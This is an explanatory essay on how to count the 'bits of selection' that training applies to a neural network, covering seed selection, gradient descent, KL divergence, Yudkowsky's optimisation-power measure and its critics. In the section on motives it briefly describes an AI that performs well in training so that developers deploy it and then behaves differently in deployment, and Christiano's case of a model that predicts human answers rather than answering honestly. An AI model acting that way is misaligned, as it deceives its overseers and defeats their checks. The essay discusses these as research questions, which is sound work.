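# Measuring how much selection training applies to a neural network

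## What a bit of selection is and how training changes a network

An artificial neural network gets its behaviour from training, an automatic process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs score well on some measure. People who study AI often say that training "selects for" correct answers, flattery, or a hidden goal, and some of them measure this selection in bits. One bit of selection halves the set of remaining candidates. Going from sixteen candidates to eight takes one bit, going from sixteen to one takes four, and keeping 1 of N equally weighted candidates takes log₂ N bits.

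Suppose a developer trains 1,024 networks that differ only in their random seed (the number that fixes every random choice in a training run), tests them all, and keeps only the best. Since 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power, the developer has applied 10 bits of selection. Nobody should dispute this figure, because the candidates all exist, anyone could list them, and each counts the same.

Developers do this in practice, on a smaller scale. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. For each design, the team trained 100 probes from different seeds and kept the one with the lowest error on a validation set. Choosing one probe from 100 applies log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of selection. The chosen probe's loss on the test data was lower than the median seed's by a mean of 0.008 across designs, and a median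 of only 0.003.

So the bits measure how narrow the choice was, not how much it improved the network. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test*, ran a much larger version with image classifiers, training 60,000 times with the same recipe and changing only the seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best runs exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. Picking the best of the 60,000 runs on the first half takes 15.9 bits, but that run did no better than average on the second half. The top quarter of runs on the first half (2 bits) beat the average on the second by 0.02 percentage points, so nearly all of the selection was for luck with particular images.

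This need not hold for other properties. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines whether one can prove that small changes to an input won't change a network's answer. Across just ten seeds, the best and worst differed by 83 percentage points. Seeds that did well on one set of test data also tended to do well on another, with correlations of 96.3% and 45.5% on different datasets, against 3.1% in Jordan's work. Picking the best of ten seeds takes only 3.3 bits of selection, but it could easily improve robustness more than Jordan's 15.9 bits improved his networks.

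Even in the clean case, someone has to decide which networks count as candidates. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) calls networks that differ only in seed a "small biased slice" of the family that one design can produce, because the other training settings could vary too. Choosing one network after trying 32 seeds at each of 32 learning rates is also a choice among 1,024 networks, or 10 bits, but from a different set of candidates.

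### How a network changes during training

The developer's 10 bits cover only the final choice among finished networks. They don't include the training in each of the 1,024 runs, which improved the networks more than that choice did. Jordan's networks started at about 10% accuracy, which is chance level with ten classes of image, and ended above 94%.

An ordinary run goes like this. The network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next, start at random values. The network processes a batch of training examples, and a formula, the loss, turns its errors into a single number, where lower is better. Then comes gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For every weight it works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly, and it moves all of them at once:

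new weights = old weights − learning rate × slope of the loss

Suppose a network has a single weight w, the loss is w², and w is 3. The slope there is 6, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves to 3 − 0.1 × 6 = 2.4, and the loss drops from 9 to 5.76. Real training repeats this step many thousands of times, usually with a fresh random batch of examples each time, which is why the method is called *stochastic* gradient descent.

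Training changes one set of weights step by step, and there is no second network to discard. A commenter on the essay *Optimisation* objected to calling gradient descent selective because it has no pool of candidates, but others in the same discussion disagreed.

If there are candidates, they could be in parameter space or function space. Parameter space is the set of all settings of a network's weights. A network with a billion weights is one point in a billion-dimensional space, and gradient descent moves that point. Function space is the set of all input-output behaviours that those settings produce. The two spaces differ because many settings give the same behaviour. *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required* gives the standard reason, which is that renumbering the hidden units (those between input and output), along with their connections, doesn't change what the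 network computes. In some networks, flipping the sign of a hidden unit also changes nothing if the signs of the connections on both sides are flipped with it. In such a network with a single layer of ten hidden units, these two operations alone give 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, settings with identical behaviour.

The number of bits depends on whether we count weight settings or functions. Suppose a tiny network has eight possible weight settings. Five compute function A, and the other three compute B, C and D, one each. If training ends at A, the result is 5/8 of the weight settings, or 0.68 bits, but 1/4 of the functions, or 2 bits. If training ends at B, the result is 3 bits counting weight settings and 2 bits counting functions. Switching from weight settings to functions can therefore raise or lower the figure. Mingard, Valle Peréz and colleagues (2021) work with probabilities over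 functions. They also point out that deep networks typically perform best with many more parameters than data points, when a great many weight settings can fit the same training data.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the two usual stages of training a language model. In pretraining, the network starts from random weights and learns to predict how documents continue, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Post-training then starts from this predictor and turns it into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers that the developer has picked. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model gives each one a score (the reward), and gradient descent makes high-scoring answers more likely.

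The starting model for each stage is the model before that stage begins. In pretraining, the starting model has random weights. In reinforcement learning, it already writes fluent text and can often solve the task some of the time, so an outcome that would be very surprising from random weights may be ordinary for this model.

### Bits, nats and KL divergence

Counting works when the candidates are finite in number and equally weighted. Otherwise one needs probabilities. An outcome with probability p is worth −log₂ p bits, so a 1 in 8 chance is worth 3 bits. The natural logarithm gives the value in nats instead, and the same 1 in 8 chance is worth 2.08 nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The two units are easy to confuse, and the resulting error can be large, since 10 bits means 1 in 1,024 while 10 nats means 1 in about 22,000.

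The probabilities come from a reference distribution, which assigns each candidate a probability and so determines how rare the outcome is. In the seed example it was flat, with 1/1,024 for every network. If there are four candidates, A to D, and training ends at D, a flat reference gives D a probability of 1/4 and the outcome 2 bits. A reference of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 gives D a probability of 1/8 and the same outcome 3 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the term "default distribution" and says it can be read as what one would expect to happen if nobody acted. That reading is natural for an agent making a decision, but its equivalent for a training run is less clear, since a network that nobody trains stays at its random weights.

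Often the result of training is itself a spread of outcomes. A language model gives each possible answer some probability, and training shifts the probabilities around. The usual measure of the shift is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the average log ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to outcomes drawn from the first:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

P is the distribution after training and Q is the reference. Suppose the starting model answers "yes" to some question half the time and the trained model answers "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If the trained model always answers "yes", the divergence is exactly 1 bit, which agrees with the halving definition. Putting all the probability on one of 1,024 equally weighted networks gives 10 bits, as in the seed example.

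KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions in the 90% example changes the result to 0.74 bits. It is also infinite if the trained model sometimes produces an answer to which the reference gives probability zero. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states this condition for a common form of reinforcement learning, where the training objective rewards success and penalizes KL divergence from a frozen reference model. Selection in that setting is among answers, so a figure of 5 bits describes how one model's answers compare with another's and doesn't directly measure how rare the model is among networks.

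### Why people want the number

One use is to compare training methods. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argues that supervised learning supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens, whereas common forms of reinforcement learning supply a roughly fixed amount per attempt, however long the attempt. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which comes to about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The company used this estimate to explain why training a small add-on of 3 million parameters, with the original weights unchanged, could work as well as training the full network. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the question of why reinforcement learning works well on language models despite such estimates. These estimates count bits of information arriving through the training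 signal. Showing that each bit also halves some set of candidates would take a separate argument, which is easy to forget because both quantities are measured in bits.

A second group wants to know when optimising a proxy goes wrong. Developers can rarely score the true goal by computer, so they train a reward model to predict human preferences and optimise against that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this affects the true score, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As the KL divergence from the initial model grew, the gold score first rose and later fell. A developer who knew in advance where the score would peak could stop there.

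*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a limit of this kind in a simplified model. If the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a KL budget of K nats can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K). The limit is 2σ at two nats and 4σ at eight. The number of human comparisons used to train the reward model sets a second cap, past which a larger KL budget does not raise the limit.

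KL divergence probably can't serve both purposes. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n (drawing n outputs from a model and keeping the one that scores highest) to achieve similar improvements, and they warn against using it to compare optimisation methods. A model can drift far from its starting point in ways unrelated to the reward.

The meaning of "selects" matters much more in claims about motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motive as selected to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes that motive to gain influence over the AI's actions. On this account, several very different motives can be equally fit. One AI wants reward, another wants something else in the long run and performs well so that its developers will deploy it, and a third has a collection of narrower drives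 that happen to add up to high reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, emphasizes that AIs with these different motives can behave identically in training but very differently in deployment.

If two motives produce the same behaviour throughout training, rewarding that behaviour applies zero bits of selection between them, however many bits it applies against everything else. Which of the two the network ends up with depends on whatever made one more likely to begin with. The model's term for this is an implicit prior, and it serves as a reference distribution. So even if we know that training selects strongly for X, we know little about whether the network will end up with X. Marks and colleagues similarly claim that post-training picks out and refines one character from the many that a model learned to imitate in pretraining. To count the bits in that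 selection, one would need a list of the characters and a weight for each.

### A fraction of what?

Each of these counts of bits is minus the log of a fraction, or an average of such logs. For the seeds, the fraction is 1/1,024, and it is clear what it is a fraction of. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, stated explicitly that his measure needs a weighting over the possible outcomes to give any answer. *How to measure optimisation power* discusses the standard example of a solution so good that it would take a million random tries to match, which gives 19.9 bits. It then raises the problem of defining a random try.

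The same network, with the same training, can get very different counts of bits of selection depending on which networks it is compared with. Among Jordan's fully trained networks, about half of the runs from other seeds do at least as well as one of middling accuracy, around 94.4%, so compared with those runs it scores 1 bit. Jordan also tested 60,000 networks at their random starting weights, before any training. Their accuracy averaged about 10%, with 13.2 percentage points between the highest and the lowest, so none came near 94%. Compared with that set, the fraction doing at least as well is presumably below 1 in 60,000 and the count above 15.9 bits, though there is no way to tell from the sample how far above. A claim about how many bits of selection training applied therefore needs to specify the comparison set.

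## Measuring optimisation by the share of outcomes that are at least as good

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring an optimiser by how small a target it hits among the possible outcomes. This requires a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best but doesn't specify how much better one is than another. It also requires a measure over outcomes, which gives each outcome a weight. If there are finitely many outcomes, the weights can be equal.

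With the weights scaled to sum to one, the optimisation power of reaching outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂ (total weight of all outcomes at least as good as x)

Suppose there are eight equally weighted outcomes. Only one is as good as the best, so reaching it takes 3 bits of optimisation. Reaching the second best takes 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. The fourth best takes 1 bit and the worst takes none. The bits add up across independent goals. If a process reaches the best quarter of outcomes on one goal and the best eighth on another, its result is in the best 1/32 of the combinations, which takes 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

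Yudkowsky was thinking of minds, and he ordered outcomes by what the mind prefers. Training already provides an ordering, since lower loss is better. If the outcomes are networks, we can choose a reference distribution over networks and find the share that have a loss at least as low as the trained network's. The optimisation power of the training run is minus the log of that share.

The tiny network has eight weight settings, of which five compute function A and the other three compute B, C and D. If the losses are 0.4 for A, 0.3 for D, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C, and training ends at B, then two of the eight settings have a loss of 0.2 or less, so the measure gives 2 bits. Two of the four functions do, so counting functions gives 1 bit. Both figures are one bit lower than the earlier ones for B, because this measure also counts C, which has a lower loss than B.

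An untrained network also scores some bits of optimisation on average. If its weights are drawn from the reference distribution, and ties are rare enough to ignore, the share of networks at least as good is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average of −log₂ of this share is 1.44 bits, so one or two bits from a single run is about what one would expect if training had done nothing.

The outcomes can also be sets of answers instead of networks. Suppose a network gets 94.42% of the images right, the average in Jordan's experiment, on a test of 10,000 images in ten classes. If the reference is random guessing, the probability of doing at least that well is roughly 1 in 2 to the power of 28,000. The same network therefore gets about 28,000 bits, or 2.8 bits per image, and would get twice as many bits on a test twice as long at the same accuracy. Yudkowsky noticed a similar ambiguity with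 the chess program Deep Blue. Its programmers optimised once, when they wrote it, but one could also say that the program has to optimise every game separately.

### How the weighting changes the number

Suppose a network has a single parameter between 0 and 1, and only values up to 0.01 do well enough. If the parameter is uniformly distributed, the target has a probability of 0.01 and hitting it takes 6.6 bits. The same network can also be described by the square root of the parameter. Every value between 0 and 1 has exactly one square root in that range, so the set of possible networks is the same. The target is now every square root up to 0.1, and if the square root is uniformly distributed, hitting it takes 3.3 bits. If the square of the parameter is uniformly distributed, it takes 13.3 bits, and other powers can give any positive number of bits.

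The number of bits can also differ between ordinary descriptions of the same outcomes. In the one-weight network used earlier to illustrate gradient descent, the loss was w². If the weight is between 0 and 1, a uniform distribution over losses gives 6.6 bits for reaching a loss of 0.01, while a uniform distribution over weights gives 3.3. Learning rates are a more practical case, because developers often search them on a logarithmic scale. For learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1, reaching 0.001 or lower takes 6.8 bits if the learning rate is uniformly distributed, but 1.6 bits if its logarithm is.

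If neither of two weightings ever gives a region more than c times the weight the other gives it, the resulting measurements differ by at most log₂ c bits. In the square-root example, one weighting gives the target ten times as much weight as the other, so the measurements differ by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. But c can grow very quickly with the size of the network. If 1,000 independent parameters each have to land below 0.01, the two weightings give about 6,600 and 3,300 bits.

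The difficulty is older than neural networks. The principle of indifference holds that we should give all possibilities equal probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that this can give several answers to one question. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are uniform around the circle, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is uniform, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the disc. Getting a chord longer than the triangle's side therefore takes 1.6, 1 or 2 bits of optimisation power, respectively.

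The physicist E. T. Jaynes replied in 1973 that symmetry can settle the matter. Bertrand's question doesn't specify the circle's position or size, so the answer shouldn't depend on either, and Jaynes argued that only 1/2 meets this condition. Networks have symmetries too, such as the renumbering of hidden units, so it seems reasonable to give renumbered versions equal weight. But many different weightings do this. For example, a weighting that is uniform in every network weight and one that is uniform in the square root of every weight's size both treat the hidden units alike, but they give different numbers of bits.

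### Size, difficulty and evidence

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, published several objections to the measure in 2012. In one of his examples, an agent has to print a whole number and prefers smaller ones, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are ten billion possible outputs and the agent gets 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it gets 66 bits for the same 0. Similarly, suppose we let every weight in a network range from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1, and none of the added settings works well. If all settings count equally, this adds 3.3 bits per weight, or 3.3 million bits for a network with a million weights, even though training has done nothing different.

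The measure also ignores how hard the target is to find. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined having to output ten million bits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, so success takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. Far more strings would play as a pleasant song, so writing a song takes fewer bits of optimisation, yet most people would call it the harder task. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because a short program for it comes to mind at once. If one could only try random strings and check whether each passed, the first task would be harder.

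I think that's a fair reply for the measure as he intended it.

The number of bits doesn't measure effort. Two training runs that reach the same loss get the same number of bits, even if one took a thousand times as many steps. Another commenter distinguishes power, which shows in results, from effort or "optimization pressure", which depends on how the searcher works.

Armstrong pointed out that the measure depends on results rather than ability, so an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant. He didn't regard this as a drawback, but it matters for training. If the reference is random weights, a short run that barely changes an excellent pretrained model is credited with nearly everything the earlier training achieved.

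*Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation*, by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, addresses some of this by measuring optimisation from a starting point. It calls the quantity "work" and defines it as the entropy of the set of configurations at least as good as the start, minus the entropy of the set at least as good as the end. If all configurations are weighted equally, this is the log of the ratio of the two sets' sizes. For example, if half of all networks are at least as good as the starting network and 1 in 1,024 are at least as good as the trained one, training has done 10 − 1 = 9 bits of work. The short run from an excellent model is now credited with only the few bits it added. Power would be work divided by time, and one could also divide by energy or computation.

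DragonGod holds that work exists only relative to a stated space of configurations, a probability measure on it, and one or more objectives, so a process has no general amount of optimisation of its own. Armstrong's two printers define two spaces, and there is no reason to expect the same number from both. DragonGod suggests that talking of work instead of power removes Armstrong's objections. It does seem to answer the ones about the printers and the king, but it does so by giving up on a single number for a training run. It also doesn't help anyone choose between the 6.6 bits and the 3.3.

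Yudkowsky wrote that his measure can be used directly in Bayesian updating, since a highly optimised outcome is strong evidence for an optimiser. A commenter objected that the measure uses a tail area, the probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one. The p-value in statistics is also a tail area, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Bayesian updating instead compares how probable the actual outcome is with an optimiser and without one. If we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though only 1 outcome in 1,024 would be as good by chance.

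The same mistake is easy to make about traits, by concluding that training selected for a trait because few random networks show it as strongly. Suppose 1 in 1,024 random networks flatters its users as much as a certain trained network does. If training that selected for flattery would almost always produce far more of it, the trained network's mild flattery is evidence against such selection.

Choosing the target after seeing the outcome can also inflate the measure. Any particular string of 30 coin flips has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, so an ordering that puts only the observed string on top gives it 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that describing an optimiser's target has to shorten the total description of what happens. If specifying the string itself takes 30 bits, the total description gets no shorter. The loss function passes this test easily because the developer writes it down before training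 starts, but a trait that somebody notices in the finished network may not.

### Measures that use utilities

Armstrong also objects to how the measure treats gambles. Among eight equally likely outcomes, a process that gets the best or the fourth best with equal probability averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2 bits, the same as a process that always gets the second best. If the best outcome becomes ten trillion times as valuable, the gamble is clearly the better choice, but the bits stay the same because the ranking does. If the second best then becomes almost as valuable as the best, the process that always gets it is the better choice, but both processes still average 2 bits.

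Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel tried to fix this in two 2023 posts, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* and *Optimisation Measures*. They hoped to turn optimisation from a vague idea into a quantity in bits, as Claude Shannon had done for information. Their measures use a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and take the default distribution as the reference. The zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so a good measure shouldn't depend on them.

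MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's first attempt replaces the share of probability with a share of utility. They measure utility from the worst outcome up and take the fraction of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, the best accounts for 4/7 of the total, which gives 0.81 bits. However, the result depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome can't happen. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 with zero probability raises the figure for the best outcome to 1.58 bits. By their formula, the figure approaches Yudkowsky's, here log₂ 3, as the added outcome gets worse, although they write that such an addition can make it arbitrarily low.

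They also consider a proposal by John Wentworth, who showed that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the length of a description in a suitable code. The code assigns each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, so each extra unit of expected utility saves exactly one bit. An action that raises expected utility from 3 to 5 therefore saves 2 bits, but if we halve the unit, the same action raises it from 6 to 10 and saves 4 bits.

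The second post turns their wishes into six formal requirements and checks several measures against them. Alex Altair tentatively suggested one of these measures, the proportional gain in expected utility. Scott Garrabrant suggested another, explained below.

| Requirement | Yudkowsky | Altair | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes in the inputs never make the result jump | no | yes | yes |
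| Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing | yes | yes | yes |
| Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing | yes | no | yes |
| Unchanged expected utility gives zero | no | yes | yes |
| Higher expected utility gives a higher result | no | yes | yes |
| A gamble gets the average of what its parts get | yes | yes | no |

Their counterexample for Yudkowsky's measure uses the same three outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4. One action always gets the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3 and 0.58 bits. Another gets the worst or the best with equal probability, which lowers the expected utility to 2 but raises the average to 0.79 bits. Altair's measure fails differently, because it can change when the same preferences are expressed with a different utility function. If utility is accuracy, going from 10% to 94.42% is a gain of 8.4 times the starting value, but if utility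 is minus the error rate, the same improvement is a gain of 0.94 times the size of the starting value.

The impossibility result is that a measure meets all six requirements only if it is expected utility in disguise. It must take the expected utility after the action, in some choice of unit, with the zero set so that the default scores zero. The simplest case is

(expected utility after the action − default expected utility) / (utility gap between two fixed outcomes)

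In the accuracy example, if the unit is the gap between all wrong and all right, this comes to 0.84. That is just the improvement in accuracy, calculated without using any candidates. A seventh requirement was that the measure be "interesting and not weird", which partly means that it should not merely repeat expected utility.

The proof assumes finitely many outcomes, a utility function and a given default distribution. The seventh requirement is informal, so there is no proof that all seven conflict. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the result "moderately strong evidence" and leave open that a cleverly chosen unit could give something interesting. A commenter on the first post had suggested one candidate unit, the standard deviation of default utility. Measuring the action's utility gain in this unit has the required form wherever the standard deviation isn't zero, although the answer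 is no longer in bits.

One can also reject some of the requirements. One commenter asked why a menial job should count as more optimisation than getting away with an armed robbery, just because the job pays more. The robbery is presumably harder. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel found this reasonable, but noted that one may want to count only useful optimisation. For selection in training, the commenter's view seems better, since the choice among Jordan's 60,000 runs was narrow even though it improved almost nothing.

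People also disagree about whether a definition of optimisation should include utilities. Altair argues for using an ordering alone, while *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes that approach as quite limiting. Gradient descent falls somewhere between the two. Replacing a loss of w² with its square root does not change the ranking of networks, so Yudkowsky's bits stay the same. But at w = 3 the slope drops from 6 to 1, so training takes a different step.

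Garrabrant's proposal gives up the averaging requirement. It starts from disturbance, meaning how far an action shifts the distribution of outcomes away from the default, whether for better or worse, and uses KL divergence to measure it. The amount of optimisation is then the least disturbance that could have achieved an expected utility at least as high:

OP = the smallest D(default‖new), over all new distributions at least as good as the actual one

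Suppose a model gives a good answer half the time and each of two equally bad answers a quarter of the time. After training, the probabilities are 75%, 20% and 5%, a disturbance of 0.37 bits. The model could have reached 75% good answers with a disturbance of only 0.21 bits by keeping the two bad answers equally likely, at 12.5% each. Garrabrant's measure counts only those 0.21 bits as optimisation and the rest as wasted. This is attractive for fine-tuning because it leaves out drift unrelated to the reward.

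However, this measure puts the default first in the divergence, so the result is infinite if training makes the good answer certain. The usual order, with the trained model first, gives 1 bit here.

### What would have happened without the optimiser

Every measure that counts bits against a default needs someone to choose the default. Yudkowsky's post allows two readings of it. One can count possible outcomes, or one can ask how probable the result would be without an optimiser, which is how *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power* summarises the idea. The two readings can give very different results. In an example from the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a robot tidies a room. Counting the two possible outcomes, tidy and untidy, gives 1 bit. If the probability of a tidy room without the robot is 1 in 2,048, the second reading gives 11 bits.

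Some commenters objected that the second reading makes optimisation depend on what the observer knows. Somebody who knew everything would never be surprised, so nothing would count as an optimiser. The reply was that the 11 bits compare the actual room with a room that has no robot in it, and knowing that the robot works doesn't change the second room. One could even run the experiment by messing up the room the same way twice and putting the robot in only once. The critics weren't satisfied, and one wrote that finding the default distribution is "the entire problem", since deciding what would probably happen anyway already means deciding which tasks are hard.

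Another commenter argued that some kind of default is unavoidable. Suppose the laws of physics hold in the first outcome on a list and break in a different way in each of the others. Anyone who prefers the first outcome gets an enormous number of bits for doing nothing, unless the default gives the impossible outcomes almost no weight. A uniform default is fine if we know that all the outcomes are equally possible. Without that knowledge, the commenter argued, a measure presented as needing no default probably still has a hidden one.

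A later essay, quoted in the comments on *Optimisation Measures*, explains why the default is hard to construct. In its example, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you'll arrive. Measuring the friend's optimisation power requires a default for comparison, such as a driver who turns at random at every junction. You can't read this default off your actual beliefs, because you expect the friend to get you there whichever turns they take. You have to forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport while keeping everything else you know about the city, the car and the roads. The essay suggests that any general procedure for this would probably have to detect agents first, in order to determine what to forget.

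For training, at least, the process to leave out is easy to identify. A developer can skip gradient descent and test networks at their random starting weights, as Jordan did. This is close to the experiment with the two rooms, and estimates of how much of weight space has low loss often start from the same distribution. But people chose the architecture and the spread of the starting weights because gradient descent works well with them, often after trying designs that failed. The bits measure only the effect of the gradient steps if the baseline keeps those choices. Otherwise, they also include the designers' work, and somebody has to decide how probable each design would have been without the designers.

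## Whether gradient descent chooses among candidates

Someone who doubts that training applies any definite number of bits of selection can argue as follows.

1. A number of bits of selection is minus the log of a fraction of candidates, or an average of such logs.
2. A fraction of candidates requires a set of candidates and a weighting over that set.
3. Gradient descent moves one network along one path. It supplies no set of candidates and no weighting.
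4. Many sets and weightings are defensible, and they give very different numbers.

Therefore there is no fact about how many bits of selection training applied.

The first two steps follow from the definitions of a bit and a reference distribution. The example of the network whose single parameter got 3.3, 6.6 or 13.3 bits supports the fourth step. The main disagreement is about whether gradient descent lacks candidates to choose among.

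*Optimisation* counts gradient descent on Atari games as a selective process, along with bacteria developing antibiotic resistance. It contrasts these with predictive processes, such as a hacker working out how to get into a secure system. A commenter objected that the other selective processes start with a varied population and remove part of it, leaving a remainder with more of some quality. Gradient descent doesn't accept or reject anything, and nothing in it competes. The commenter thought this might matter in practice, citing work in which evolution strategies (which try random changes to the weights) affected a language model differently from gradient descent.

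Two replies proposed what the missing candidates might be. One was that gradient descent chooses among all the small steps it could take from its current weights, using the slope of the loss as its criterion. The other was that the candidates are circuits, small working parts that exist by chance in the random starting network, and that training strengthens the useful ones. Even if training works this way, nobody has a list of the circuits. A network with a million weights has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 subsets of weights. Picking one takes a million bits if every subset counts equally, but about 10 bits if only a thousand subsets compute anything.

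Another commenter cited AI safety researcher Abram Demski's distinction between selection and control. A selection process can try out candidates, score each one and keep the best, while a control process gets only one attempt. A thermostat, for example, can't run the same evening several times and keep the most comfortable result, so it has to respond to the temperature as it changes.

Gradient descent has features of both. A developer can copy a network, score any setting of its weights and go back to a saved copy if a run goes badly, which has no equivalent for a thermostat. Within a run, though, gradient descent works much like the thermostat, measuring the current state, making a correction and measuring again. Counting bits for a thermostat requires a default, as it did for the robot that tidies a room.

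### What it means to spend bits

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote about training as though it had a limited number of bits to use. He considered a model that learns to answer questions about the world, which could either answer honestly or predict what a human would say. The two give different answers whenever the human is mistaken.

Christiano compared these possibilities using a simplicity prior, a reference distribution that halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description. In his example, the model's representation of the world takes a trillion bits to describe. Honest answering takes another 10,000 bits, while predicting the human takes only 1,000, because the representation already includes humans. The human-predictor therefore has a description 9,000 bits shorter, and the prior gives it 2 to the power of 9,000 times as much weight.

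He proposed removing this advantage by building a model with both ways of answering and requiring their answers to agree on the training questions. For example, the two ways of answering might take 11,000 bits to specify, and the world knowledge a trillion. Half of the world knowledge is specified directly, and the other half is filled in at random, repeatedly, until the two sets of answers agree. If only 1 in 2 to the power of 10,000 random completions passes, requiring agreement reduces the total by 10,000 bits, to a trillion plus 1,000. This is the same total as for the human-predictor alone.

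One reader thought the saving should be 9,000 bits, the difference between the two ways of answering. Christiano replied that the relevant fraction was the share of all possible functions that answer questions correctly, which he had put at 1 in 2^10,000. So even in this example, people could get different numbers of bits by taking fractions of different things.

Another commenter didn't see how each bit of selection could halve a finite set of models in gradient descent. Halving makes sense for rejection sampling, which draws candidates at random until one passes a test. Gradient descent doesn't work this way, and neither does any other method that can't "teleport" through parameter space. The commenter also noticed that Christiano's formula added distances between weight settings to log probabilities, as if both were in the same units.

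A reply dealt with the units. Penalising a network for the squared distance between its weights and their starting values is equivalent to using a bell-curve prior centred on those values. Christiano had treated gradient descent as roughly a method of fitting the data with such a penalty. If the bell curve has standard deviation σ for each weight, and the weights move a total distance d, the log of the prior density falls by

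d² / (2σ²) nats

If d is 10, the fall is 50 nats (72 bits) with σ = 1 and 200 nats (289 bits) with σ = 0.5. A developer who adds an explicit penalty chooses σ by doing so. Plain gradient descent has no such penalty, so the same path from the same starting weights is compatible with both figures.

Christiano's calculation didn't require gradient descent to work by halving a set of models, though the commenter was right that it doesn't work that way. Christiano used rejection sampling to define which models he wanted training to favour, and he hoped that alternating gradient steps on two sets of weights could approximate the result. A later explanation of his proposal also uses rejection sampling as a stand-in for gradient descent, with the caveat that the comparison is imperfect. The bits describe how much weight the prior gives to a model, whether or not the alternatives were evaluated during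 training.

Christiano also suggested compressing the individual gradient steps instead of the full model. The candidates would then be updates to a network, which makes the comparison with evolution more natural.

### When mutation and selection act like gradient descent

Oly Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, showed that a process with real candidates can behave like gradient descent. His simplest model has a parent whose genome is a list of numbers, like the weights of a network. Fitness takes the place of the loss, and higher is better. The parent produces an exact copy of itself and a mutant, whose mutation is equally likely to point in any direction. One of the two survives. The mutant's chance of surviving depends only on how much fitter it is than the copy, and a larger advantage never lowers that chance. If the copy survives, it tries again with a new mutation. The next step is the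 first mutation to survive, so if x is the parent's genome and δ is the mutation,

P(step δ) ∝ P(mutation δ arises) × P(survival, given f(x + δ) − f(x))

where f is fitness. For a very small mutation, the difference in fitness is the length of the mutation, times the slope, times the cosine of the angle between the mutation and the steepest uphill direction. Every mutation that veers to one side of that direction has a mirror image that veers equally far to the other side. The two are equally likely to arise and equally likely to survive, so their sideways parts cancel on average. The average step therefore points straight up the slope.

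For example, suppose there are two weights, and fitness rises to the right with a slope of 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let mutations have length 0.1 and go right, left, up or down with equal probability. The fitness differences are 0.2, −0.2, 0 and 0. If the survival probability is 1/(1 + e^(−difference)), the mutants survive about 55%, 45%, 50% and 50% of the time. Of the surviving mutations, 27.5% go right, 22.5% go left, 25% go up and 25% go down. Their average step is 0.005 to the right.

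This process has candidates and a weighting, so we can measure its selection in bits. The KL divergence of the surviving mutations from all mutations is about 0.004 bits per step. If mutations instead have length 0.005 and only fitter mutants survive, every step is 0.005 to the right, which gives the same average. But keeping only one direction out of four takes 2 bits per step, more than 500 times as many.

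Sourbut's argument applies to both survival rules, because it assumes almost nothing about the rule's shape. So even if gradient descent is like mutation and selection, we still don't know whether to credit it with 0.004 bits of selection or 2. The argument also shows only that a process with candidates can look like gradient descent, which doesn't mean that gradient descent has candidates.

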